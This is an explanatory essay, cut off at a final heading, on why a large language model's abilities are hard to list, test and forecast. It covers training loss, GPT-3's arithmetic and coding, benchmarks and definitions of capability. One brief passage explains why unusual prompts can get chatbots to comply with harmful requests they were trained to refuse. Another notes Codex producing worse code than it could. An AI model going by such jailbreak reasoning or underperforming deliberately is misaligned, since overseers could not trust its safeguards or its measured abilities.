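# Why it is hard to say what a large language model can do

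## What a language model is trained to do, and why its abilities are not listed anywhere

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to translate, summarise documents, answer questions and write software. Developers trained each model to predict the next piece of text across a very large and varied body of writing. They did not build in most of its abilities individually, so they had to find out what the model could do after training it.

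Someone who writes an ordinary accounting program writes the tax calculation and the invoice printing as separate functions, and a manual can list them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that modern AI methods mostly harness a predictor trained on a huge collection of data, which is simpler than a separate technique for each ability and harder to interpret. Making that predictor neither requires nor produces a list of abilities.

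### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. Given any stretch of text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Greene (2026) describes the training procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model begins with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It predicts each token in a sequence of real text from the tokens before it. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real text more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is always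 the next token. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), gives this as one reason why such training scales so well, since paying people to annotate examples had limited earlier methods.

Written out, the loss is

loss = average, over all tokens, of −log p(next token | text so far)

where p(next token | text so far) is the probability the model gave to the token that really followed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

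| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average of the last column is 2.30, which is the loss on this sentence. Researchers often quote the exponential of the loss, called perplexity. Here it is 10, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. If more training raised the probability of "chocolate" to 0.16, the loss would drop to 1.61 and the perplexity to 5. The loss could never reach zero on ordinary text, because people like many things besides chocolate and no reader could be sure which one was coming. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits, and Greene shows that it equals the average number of bits per token needed to store the text without error using the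 model. This is why Pachocki can call a predictor and a compressor equivalent.

Nothing in the formula refers to a task. The token after "17 + 25 =" enters the average in the same way as the token after "I really like". Being able to add helps a model predict the first token, and being able to translate helps it predict the second half of a bilingual document. But a model can also lower its loss by memorising a common phrase or getting the commas right. The loss combines all of these gains into one number, and nobody can work out from that number how much each one contributed.

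Developers watch that number closely. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The newer models predict OpenAI's code much better, but the loss does not show which new tasks they can do. Raschka also notes that the loss measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, although he finds it fascinating how well it still tracks the performance people perceive.

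Theory does not connect a model's training loss to its performance on a particular task either. Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford asked when a small loss in the original training implies that the model can reach a small loss on a particular task after being adapted to it. The two losses are averages over different collections of text, one over all the training data and the other over, say, medical questions. Connecting them requires assumptions about how the two collections relate, and Bommasani's group judged that the field generally lacked the mathematical tools to do this.

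### Prompts, examples and further training

A model trained only on broad text is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, which is called the prompt. If the prompt is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since books and websites also contain lists of questions. Getting useful work from a base model therefore takes some adaptation.

The older way to adapt a language model to a task is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, reports that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. The paper tests an alternative in which the parameters stay the same, the prompt alone conveys the task, and the model continues the pattern in the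 prompt. For translation into French, a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the word to translate. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, such as "dog = chien". A few-shot prompt contains several, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, which was as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once.

Picking up a task from the prompt in this way is called in-context learning. The model may learn something new from the examples or recognise a pattern from its training, and Brown and colleagues intended the word "learning" to cover both possibilities.

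In-context learning makes a model's abilities much harder to list. Fine-tuning a model requires somebody to choose a task and collect data for it, which leaves a record of the task. But any user can give a model a new task by typing a sentence in a prompt, even if nobody has thought of that task before.

Today's assistants have also had more training after the base stage. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the training rewards the good ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant among the purposes of this training. Developers do aim at particular skills at this stage, but those aims are not a full list of the model's abilities, because the later training works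 on a base model whose contents nobody has catalogued. According to Raschka, the first stage equips the model with knowledge and the later stage lets the model access it.

The later stage can matter a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss after the first stage but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the same OpenAI data as showing little change in first-stage training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of what OpenAI's models gained in that time would not have shown in the loss.

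### The simplest question about a model

Unlike a language model's abilities, an image classifier's can be stated in one sentence. Its designers decide before training that it will take a photograph and output one label, such as a bird species, from a fixed set, so they already know what the system is for and what would count as a mistake.

Even that line leaves out a lot. In the Stanford report's section on interpretability, John Hewitt, Armin Thomas and their co-authors note that a system with a single task may respond quite differently to two inputs that look alike to a person, or do worse on one group of people than on another. They then discuss foundation models, the report's name for models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many uses. Large language models are the best-known kind. Every difficulty with the bird classifier applies to each task such a model can perform,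 and there may be infinitely many tasks. Researchers must first find out what those tasks are, which they already know for the classifier.

Hewitt, Thomas and their co-authors give the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word but which could also do simple arithmetic and some computer programming when a prompt supplied a few examples. They conclude from this that even what looks like the simplest question about a foundation model, "what capabilities does it have?", is hard to answer. They describe the space of tasks it can perform as "generally large and unknown", and add that no general method exists for determining in advance whether a model will have a given capability. They also leave open whether a model uses one set of internal mechanisms for all its tasks or behaves more like many separate models. The answer affects how much a result on one task can reveal about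 another.

Nobody has listed every use of a spreadsheet, but its maker can list the functions that those uses combine. No such list exists for a language model. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI did not specifically train GPT-3 for in-context learning, which is how users set it tasks, and nobody anticipated that it would have this ability.

### Listing, testing and foreseeing

Saying what a language model can do involves three separate problems: listing the tasks, finding out whether a model can do a task on the list, and predicting what the next model will be able to do. A method may help with one of these and not the others.

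Lawmakers have also found it hard to list what these models can do. The European Union's AI Act has to define the general-purpose models it regulates. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Act refers to a model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", which critics found vague. The European Commission's guidelines do not list those tasks either. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, the Commission offered an "indicative criterion" because it considered a precise definition impossible when the potential capabilities and uses vary so widely.

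Researchers have gone further than the lawyers. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sorts what existing studies test into a codebook of 91 subskills. The sorting is complicated because one task may draw on several capabilities, and one capability may appear in quite different tasks. It also revealed uneven coverage, since a field can look well studied when most of the studies examine the same subskill. This helps identify neglected areas. But such a codebook starts from abilities that people have already thought of, and GPT-3's programming is a reminder that these may not include some of the important ones.

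According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some AI developers specify in advance a few capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. They then test for those capabilities. The list is incomplete, but it is short enough for a company to act on, and the approach works to the extent that the company has guessed the right dangers.

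The usual way to find out whether a model can do a listed task is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing earns 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores rose from 32.4% for GPT-2 and 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. By then the test could measure little further improvement, because around 6.5% of its questions contain errors and no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

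A score also depends on decisions that have little to do with ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, or 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. The scores differ because the model's safeguards blocked answers in sensitive fields. The higher score better reflects what the model knows, while the lower one better reflects what a customer would get from it. GPT-3's score on a set of trivia questions varied less, from 64.3% with no examples in the prompt to 71.2% with several.

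A tester who relies on human intuitions about difficulty also cannot safely infer how well a model will do one task from how well it does a similar one. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models averaged 100% at adding three small numbers but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid. Behavioural economists, who use both tasks in experiments with people, have traditionally treated the addition as more demanding.

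Predicting a model's abilities before it is trained is a different problem, because there is no model to test yet. Kaplan says that the loss can help to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but a forecast of general strength does not show which particular abilities the model will have. When OpenAI released its loss figures, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. This claim is so sweeping that a single counterexample would refute it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) make a similar but more measured judgement in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review to which over 100 experts contributed. They write that how and why models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", in a passage reproduced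 in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

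## Two early cases: arithmetic and programming in GPT-3

Hewitt, Thomas and their co-authors use two examples from GPT-3, arithmetic and programming, both of which became known in 2020. OpenAI's researchers tested how well the model could do arithmetic before publishing their paper, which contains no programming test. Most people learned that GPT-3 could write code from outside users, who posted their experiments online soon after they got access to the model.

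OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in May of that year. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of the same type. In a statement about the paper, Brown and colleagues wrote that they had set out to make a much larger model and that few-shot learning had "emerged" from it. The previous model, GPT-2, had already shown a weak form of in-context learning, and they had thought it plausible that the ability would grow with size. But they could not tell from this which tasks GPT-3 could learn from a prompt, so they had to test it on some.

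### Ten kinds of sum

The arithmetic test consisted of ten tasks, each with 2,000 randomly generated problems in plain English. One prompt from Brown and colleagues ends with "Q: What is 98 plus 45? A:", and GPT-3 got the point only if it continued with exactly 143. An answer with one wrong digit counted for no more than gibberish. In the few-shot condition, 50 solved problems came before the question. "Two-digit" here means any number from 0 to 99, and the other labels work in the same way. These were the scores, in percent:

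| Task | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 98 + 45 | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 17 − 14 | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 |
| 3-digit addition | 556 + 497 | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 509 − 488 | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 |
| 4-digit addition | 9923 + 617 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 6209 − 3365 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 |
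| 5-digit addition | 65360 + 16204 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 40649 − 78746 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 95 × 45 | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Two operations on 1-digit numbers | 6 + (4 × 8) | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

The paper reports the score for three-digit addition as 80.2% in its text and 80.4% in its table. With 2,000 problems per task, the random choice of problems could shift a score by about two percentage points at most, so the large differences in the table are real.

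A model that always answered 99, the most common sum, would get 1% of the two-digit additions right. GPT-3 got 76.9% right with no examples and 99.6% with a single solved example. Since nobody could learn addition from one sum, GPT-3 must already have been able to add, and the example probably helped it recognise what sort of text should come next. Brown and colleagues similarly concluded that adapting to the task, or at the very least recognising it, was important for getting the answers right. A tester who had only tried prompts with no examples would have reported that GPT-3 gets almost a quarter of two-digit additions wrong.

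Some of GPT-3's arithmetic results would be surprising in a student. It scored 94.2% on three-digit subtraction but only 80.4% on three-digit addition. The paper does not explain the difference, which may be partly because half of all three-digit sums have four digits, while differences never do. GPT-3 also scored only 21.3% on problems such as 9 × (7 + 5), which use only one-digit numbers but require two operations. That score could not have been guessed from the entry "adds two-digit numbers: 100%" on a list of GPT-3's abilities.

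### Had the model memorised the answers?

GPT-3's perfect score on two-digit addition may come from memorisation, because there are only 10,000 such problems and the web contains many sums. Three-digit addition is a better test because there are a million possible problems. To check for memorisation, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, writing each one in two forms, such as "556 + 497 =" and "556 plus 497". They found 17 of the additions, and 2 of the 2,000 three-digit subtractions.

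GPT-3 answered about 1,600 of the additions correctly. Even if it had memorised all 17 test sums found in its training data, they would account for only about 1% of its right answers.

The search would, however, have missed the same sum written in words, with the two numbers swapped, or without spaces around the plus sign. It would also have missed a hotel bill that lists 556 and 497 above a total of 1,053. Text of this kind gives a model the same information as a line from an arithmetic book, and nobody can tell from the count of 17 how much of it the training data contained.

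The five-digit scores look like failures, but they are better evidence against memorisation. There are ten billion five-digit additions. To get 9.3% of them right from memory alone, GPT-3 would have needed to store several hundred million sums. Zong and Krishnamachari (2022), in *A Survey on GPT-3*, put its training data at around 500 billion tokens. If each sum took up about ten tokens, five-digit additions alone would have had to make up roughly 1 or 2% of that text, which is very hard to believe.

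Brown and colleagues also looked at the wrong answers. Many came from not carrying a 1, which they took as a sign that GPT-3 was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation" and not looking up the answer in a memorised table. For example, adding 556 and 497 one column at a time and dropping the carries gives 943 instead of 1,053.

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model that had memorised only the sums of single digits, and applied them to each column separately, would also fail to carry. But the units column produces a carry in 45% of random two-digit additions, so a model that never carried would score 55% on them, and about 30% on three-digit additions. GPT-3 scored 100% and 80.4%, so it allowed for the carry most of the time, by whatever method.

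The argument also depends on too sharp a contrast between memory and calculation. Children who add in columns have memorised the single-digit sums too, and their method is general because of the procedure they use to combine them. GPT-3's answers strongly suggest that it had some general procedure, at least for short numbers, but finding out what it was requires studying the inside of a model.

### Commas and backward words

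People learn to add digit by digit, but GPT-3 received numbers as tokens that often contained several digits. One number may be a single token while the next is split into several. The blog post *bpe blues +* shows how GPT's software splits the numbers up to 9999. Of the four-digit numbers, 2.0% form a single token, 95.7% form two and 2.4% form three, such as 4761, which becomes 4, 76 and 1. Two-token numbers split at different places, so a token such as 76 may stand for hundreds in one number and tens in another. The post suggests that this makes arithmetic look harder for GPT, but also describes a puzzle, since splitting words this way had seemed just as limiting and GPT handled words very well.

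Users soon found that GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose severalfold when they wrote long numbers with commas. Commas break a number into groups of at most three digits, counted from the right, so that thousands line up with thousands. They may also be more common in text that contains correct sums. The effect lasted for several years. On additions such as 8,302,080 + 3,529,456, commas raised the accuracy of the later model GPT-3.5 from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Without commas, these models' software split numbers into threes from the left. The numbers in this example became 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and the answer became 118, 315, 36, so the groups in the answer did not line up with those in the question.

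Explaining to GPT-3 how to add did not help as readily as punctuation did. In MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, researchers wrote out the steps of the addition in the prompt and tested the model on 100 pairs of numbers of each length. Their first impression was that the steps did not help.

GPT-3's scores of 25 to 27% on four-digit arithmetic therefore depended on how the numbers were written as well as on the model's ability to do arithmetic. The scores were correct for the prompts that Brown and colleagues used, but they were not the limit of what GPT-3 could do with four-digit numbers, since users got better results by adding a comma.

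Tokens probably also explain much of the model's most complete failure. Brown and colleagues gave it frequent English words spelled backwards, such as "taefed" for "defeat", after 100 solved examples. GPT-3 got 0.44% of them right, and the smaller models in the family also failed. Yet with the same number of examples, GPT-3 could recover words such as "reciprocal" from "r e!c.i p r o.c a/l" 67.2% of the time. Most people would find the two tasks about equally easy. But GPT-3 often represents an ordinary word as a single token, which doesn't show its individual letters. The spaces and punctuation in the second task separate the letters, which probably gave the model access to them one by one.

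Examples seem to have helped more in this second task than in addition. GPT-3 cleaned up 8.26% of the words without any examples and 45.4% with one. Brown and colleagues inferred that the model was learning the task from the prompt, since such strings are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, though they could not confirm that none were in the training data. The score without examples could also be low because the instruction, "unscramble the letters into a word", described the task badly. If so, the examples mainly clarified what the researchers wanted.

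### Web pages from plain descriptions

In June 2020 OpenAI gave selected people access to GPT-3 in a private test. The next month MIT Technology Review reported in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* that the company wanted outside developers to help it explore what the model could do.

Sharif Shameem, who had co-founded a company called Debuild, was one of the developers who did so. In July he set GPT-3 up to continue a description with HTML, the language for writing web pages. He could then type "a button that looks like a watermelon", or ask for large red text welcoming readers to a newsletter and a blue button for subscribing, and get code that produced what he had described. Business Insider reports that he also asked for the Google logo with a search box and two light grey buttons.

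A few days later, on 17 July, Shameem announced on Twitter that he had built a working app in React, a widely used tool for making interactive web pages, by describing what he wanted to GPT-3. A web developer who shared the tweet in *If any of you are on Twitter and following the tech trends* called the result amazing but was also alarmed, because only changes of style seemed to be left for a person to do. Shameem told Business Insider that he expected GPT-3 to increase the number of programmers. Simple apps of this kind often worked without changes, and others needed small corrections.

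Other users had similar successes. In *I build my ideas #8* (2020), the maker of an add-on for the design program Figma describes using GPT-3 to turn a sentence about an app into a drawing of its screen. GPT-3 turned the sentence into structured data, and the add-on turned the data into shapes on the page. The add-on could read the data only if everything came in the right order, but two examples in the prompt were enough for GPT-3 to get this right. GPT-3 also invented a description of an app of its own and wrote the data for it.

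John Carmack, who programmed the video game Doom, called the discovery that GPT-3 could "sort of write code" almost accidental. Nobody had set out to teach the model programming, but some of its training text happened to contain code.

These demonstrations are like case reports in medicine, which describe what happened to a single patient. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something never happens. Shameem's tweets showed that a model trained to predict text could write a working web page, though people could still disagree about how it did so.

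But a case report does not show how often the same thing would happen again. People who saw the demonstrations saw only what users had chosen to post, not the failed attempts. They also couldn't tell where the ability ended, since a page with a logo and two buttons doesn't show whether the model can also sort a list. It was also unclear why the demonstrations worked. Newsletter forms are everywhere on the web, and MIT Technology Review wrote that GPT-3's successes read "more like cut-and-paste jobs than original compositions". That may be a fair description of the blue subscribe button, but it is less convincing for a button that looks like a watermelon, or for a data format that a user had explained to the model only minutes before.

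One way to estimate a model's success rate in programming is to judge every program in a large collection. Zong and Krishnamachari cite researchers who examined 80 programs by GPT-3 and judged 38 to be of good quality. They concluded that the model could contribute in part to software development, but that it was too early for it to replace programmers.

### A score of zero

At OpenAI, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured programming ability more strictly in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote that GPT-3 "was not explicitly trained for code generation" but that their early experiments had shown it could write simple programs from short descriptions. They called this ability rudimentary but found it exciting, because if a model could do this much without being taught, one trained on a lot of code might do very well. They then fine-tuned GPT models on public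 code to build such a model, which they named Codex.

To measure it, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems in Python. For each problem, the model receives the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, often with an example or two of correct results, and has to write the rest. A program then runs the model's code on an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and the code counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, a site where programmers share their work and where people had already posted solutions to many published problems.

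Some of the problems are much harder than others. A single attempt by Codex had a 90% chance of passing when the task was to add 1 to every number in a list. The chance was 17% for adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and 0.5% for restoring text after another function had rotated its letters in groups of three.

With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of the set. The paper's abstract gives GPT-3's score as 0%, but according to the caption of the graph that compares the models, that score came from a GPT model with 12 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of the size of the full GPT-3. Readers of the abstract could easily think it meant the model that Shameem had used. The difference in size matters because a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters had solved only about half of the two-digit additions that the full model got right every time. The full model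 may well have done badly too, since Chen and colleagues also write that all GPT models scored near 0%.

Even a HumanEval score of zero for the full model would have been consistent with the demonstrations of July 2020. A browser will usually display a page that contains mistakes, and a person decides whether it is good enough, whereas a Python function that is right for six inputs and wrong for the seventh fails on HumanEval. A description of a web page also names most of its parts, while a function that picks out odd numbers in even positions needs a small algorithm that the model has to work out. The early users could put examples of the task into their prompts, try again when something went wrong and correct small errors by hand. The single-attempt score on HumanEval allowed for none of this.

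Chen and colleagues found that GPT models with at most a few billion parameters scored near zero even with 100 attempts per problem. For these models, at least, a low score on a single attempt reflects a real weakness at this kind of programming, not just bad luck.

Training data made a large difference. GPT-J, a model from outside OpenAI with half as many parameters as the GPT model that scored zero, solved 11.4% of the problems. Its developers had trained it on a collection of texts that was 8% code from GitHub. They gave it no special training in programming after that, so it too had picked up the skill while learning to predict a mixture of texts, but its mixture contained more code.

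Codex owed its score of 28.8% mainly to its additional training data, 159 gigabytes of Python code. The score therefore shows that the same kind of model could learn to program well, but not how well GPT-3 could already program in July 2020. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from models already trained on language made the training faster but the final result no better than starting from scratch, possibly because there was so much code to learn from.

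Neither case shows what AI can do now. By late 2026, AI systems had solved several well-known open problems in mathematics and were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

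## What counts as a task and as a capability

Brown and colleagues divided GPT-3's arithmetic test into ten tasks. They could equally have counted it as one task, or as 20,000, one for each problem. Anyone listing what a model can do has to decide how broad each entry should be and what a model must do to qualify for it.

### How many tasks are there?

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) defines a task in the usual way, as a particular specification of a problem, typically a mapping from possible inputs to outputs. Adding two-digit numbers is a task by this definition, and so is adding only the pairs that have an even sum, or only those that require a carry. The set of 10,000 two-digit additions has 2^10,000 subsets, and each one defines a task. Hardly any of these would interest anyone, so people have to pick out the few that do. A teacher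 may pick different ones from an accountant.

Notation causes the same difficulty. "556 + 497" and "556 plus 497" have the same answer but are different strings of text. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) separate the question, which is the pair of numbers, from the input, which is the text a prompting strategy turns it into. On this view, addition in two notations is one task. That suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model can add, but it works less well for a company with a million scanned invoices, since most of its trouble may come from the notation.

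*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026, Baidu) sorts test items by four features: the information given to the model, the kind of task, the operations needed to answer, and the required form of the answer. Adding numbers from a clean sentence and adding them from a messy table then fall into different groups, even if both items come from the same benchmark. These groups are more specific than a whole benchmark and give more stable results than a single item, but somebody still has to choose the labels for each feature. Ten labels per feature would give 10,000 possible groups.

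Many requests also combine several skills. A rhyming summary in French of a legal contract calls for at least four. Suppose that somebody had a complete list of 1,000 elementary skills. The number of ways to choose three of them is

1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 166,167,000

and the number of ways to choose four is 41,417,124,750. A tester who tried one combination every second would need about five years for the sets of three and 1,300 years for the sets of four. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but a shorter list doesn't help much. Even the codebook of 91 subskills yields 121,485 sets of three.

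Many of these combinations make no sense, and a tester could skip many more if success at the parts determined success at the whole. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how far it does. If the steps of a problem succeed or fail independently, their probabilities multiply, so a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, of the time. On problems from four algebraic systems, the product of the step probabilities had a correlation of between 0.69 and 0.96 with the model's actual success rate, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Li and colleagues found less regularity in competition mathematics, where performance on several combinations of operations was worse than results on pairs of operations had suggested. Testing the parts therefore helps predict success on a combination, but testers can find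 the exceptions only by testing the combination itself.

### Succeeding when it tries

Even when everyone agrees on the task, it is unclear what "the model can do it" means, partly because "the model" can refer to different things. Harding and Sharadin take it to be the network with its parameters. They treat everything around it, such as the software that cuts text into tokens and any filter that blocks answers, as part of the conditions in which it works. If a filter caught every piece of hate speech, the chatbot as a product could not produce any, but the model inside it still could. Sunehag (2026) of Google DeepMind notes in *From Grind to Grasp* that people sometimes mean the network alone and sometimes a whole workflow, in which another program checks the network's drafts and asks for new ones. A network that is right once in ten attempts looks poor by itself but very good inside such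 a workflow.

Harding and Sharadin reach their definition of "can" by starting with a crude test and correcting its faults. Their example is whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. In the crude test, he judges one vase. He could get that right by guessing, so he must judge many vases and be reliably right. This requirement also excludes a program that picks every token at random. With enough luck, the program could produce any answer that a language model produces, but nobody would credit it with the model's abilities.

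Kevin may also fail in a badly lit room and still know his vases. A better test is therefore whether he succeeds reliably under at least some conditions. For a language model, the conditions include the wording of the prompt and the rule for choosing among likely tokens. Harding and Sharadin think that people who work on machine learning usually use "capability" in this sense.

But this version still gives Kevin credit if he has seen all the vases before and memorised the answers, or if he is really sorting them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Language models have done well on tests in both ways. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known collection of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers were using to test causal reasoning. An older model, BERT, scored well at judging whether one statement follows from others, largely by using crude rules such as accepting any conclusion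 that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

The definition that Harding and Sharadin arrive at adds a condition to exclude such cases. In slightly simplified form:

*A model can do X if there are some conditions in which the following holds reliably across questions about X: if aiming at X is the best explanation of the model's output, then the output succeeds at X.*

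They call the part after "if" "trying". They say a model is trying to add when "it was adding" predicts its outputs better than any rival explanation, such as "it was multiplying" or "it was repeating something from its training data". The model doesn't need to have wishes or make an effort.

A tester can check whether a model is attempting addition by changing the input in two ways. The answer should change when the sum changes, but not when only the wording does. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, the tester can replace 23 with 24, and can separately ask for "the sum of 23 and 34". Suppose the prompt had begun with an order to output 57 whatever the question. The model would be right about 23 + 34, but it would still answer 57 after the change to 24, so it was not attempting to add. If the order had been to give a random number between 50 and 60, the model might also have answered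 57, but rewording the question would probably have produced a different number. A wrong answer can count as an attempt if it depends on the numbers and not on the phrasing.

The tester then discards every output that was not an attempt and works out how often the rest succeed. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 57 of the other 60 right. Its score is 95%, not 57%. Claude Fable 5's two scores on graduate-level science questions differ for a similar reason. Harding and Sharadin add that fewer attempts give weaker evidence.

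Separating attempts from successes helps explain why an unusual prompt can often get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. The training mostly makes the chatbot try less often and leaves its success rate when it does try about the same. Solved examples in a prompt can make a model more likely to attempt the intended task, which fits GPT-3's jump in two-digit addition after a single example.

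Harding and Sharadin discuss a case in which safety training works perfectly, so that no prompt can make the model attempt hate speech. The model may still be such that it would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Philosophers have found the same problem in human cases, such as a woman who can dance but gets nervous and flails as soon as she tries. One solution requires that some other action open to her, perhaps listening to the music, would lead to her dancing. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is open to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. On this view, the perfectly trained model lacks the ability to produce hate speech, as expected. But the view also makes ability depend partly on what the model tends to do, and the definition was meant to keep the two separate.

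The test for trying can also discard real attempts. A model that adds long numbers carelessly may give a different wrong answer each time the wording changes. Applied literally, the test classifies these mistakes as cases where the model was not trying, so the tester discards them, keeps the consistent right answers, and rates a weak adder as excellent. The test hardly works for translation, since almost any change to a sentence changes what the model has to translate. No test of behaviour can separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs. Harding and Sharadin present their test as one method among several and recommend studying the model's internal computation when behaviour does not settle the question.

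### How often, over which items and at what cost

Wang and colleagues put a number on "reliably". They define capability on a single problem by p, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. If 128 samples contain no correct answer, p is probably below about 3/128, or 0.023, and they count the model as incapable of solving that problem. They count it as capable if p is at least 0.125, because eight attempts will on average contain at least one correct answer. They call anything in between transitional.

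A threshold of one in eight makes sense for a computer program or a formal proof, where software can check the attempts and keep the good one, but much less sense for a patient who asks a medical question once. It would also be far too low for a multiple-choice test with four options, on which random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. A model that had memorised the answer would pass too. Wang and colleagues guard against guessing and memorisation by using unfamiliar algebra problems that require an exact answer, so their definition works better in their experiment than it would elsewhere.

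Li and colleagues treat a capability as a consistent pattern over a group of similar items, so neither one failure nor a low benchmark score is enough to show a weakness. In one of their cases, a model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half to 25.14 after further training. The model seemed worse at reasoning because it often kept writing after giving the correct answer. A fault in the training had left it without practice at ending a text. When Li and colleagues repaired the fault and kept the training data the same, the score rose to 66.44, which was higher than before the drop.

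Sunehag adds a limit on effort, defining a capability as the results a system can reach with stated amounts of work and outside information. Suppose one model succeeds in one attempt out of ten and another in two out of five. For at least a 90% chance of a correct answer, the weaker model needs 22 attempts and the stronger one 5. Whether the weaker model "can" solve the problem then depends on whether anyone will pay for 22 attempts. This definition describes commercial use well, but it also means that a capability can appear simply because computing has become cheaper.

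These definitions disagree about quite ordinary cases:

| Definition | Right in one attempt out of five | Right only on memorised items |
|---|---|---|
| Harding and Sharadin | Not capable, unless other conditions make it reliable | Not capable in general, but capable where no other items occur |
| Wang and colleagues | Capable | Capable of solving those problems |
| Li and colleagues | Weak, if this holds across the group | Contamination makes the score misleading |
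| Sunehag | Capable, with 11 checked attempts for 90% reliability | Capable of solving those problems |

The Codex paper defines capability more broadly in an appendix. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is hidden. A model qualifies if someone can get it to do the task with a better prompt, by fine-tuning it on much less data than it was originally trained on, or by altering the network directly. It also qualifies if it can do some other task that requires this one. They wanted to describe a model that does worse than it could. Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained code with subtle bugs than when the prompt contained correct examples, so it had evidently been capable of better.

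Chen and colleagues add that the technique must bring out an ability the model already has rather than create a new one. This sensible requirement assumes that one can already tell the two apart, which is in dispute when a model succeeds only after fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept that if a very small amount of fine-tuning is enough, the original model probably had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the amount of computation required, which would replace a yes-or-no question with a measurable quantity.

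### One prompt or every prompt

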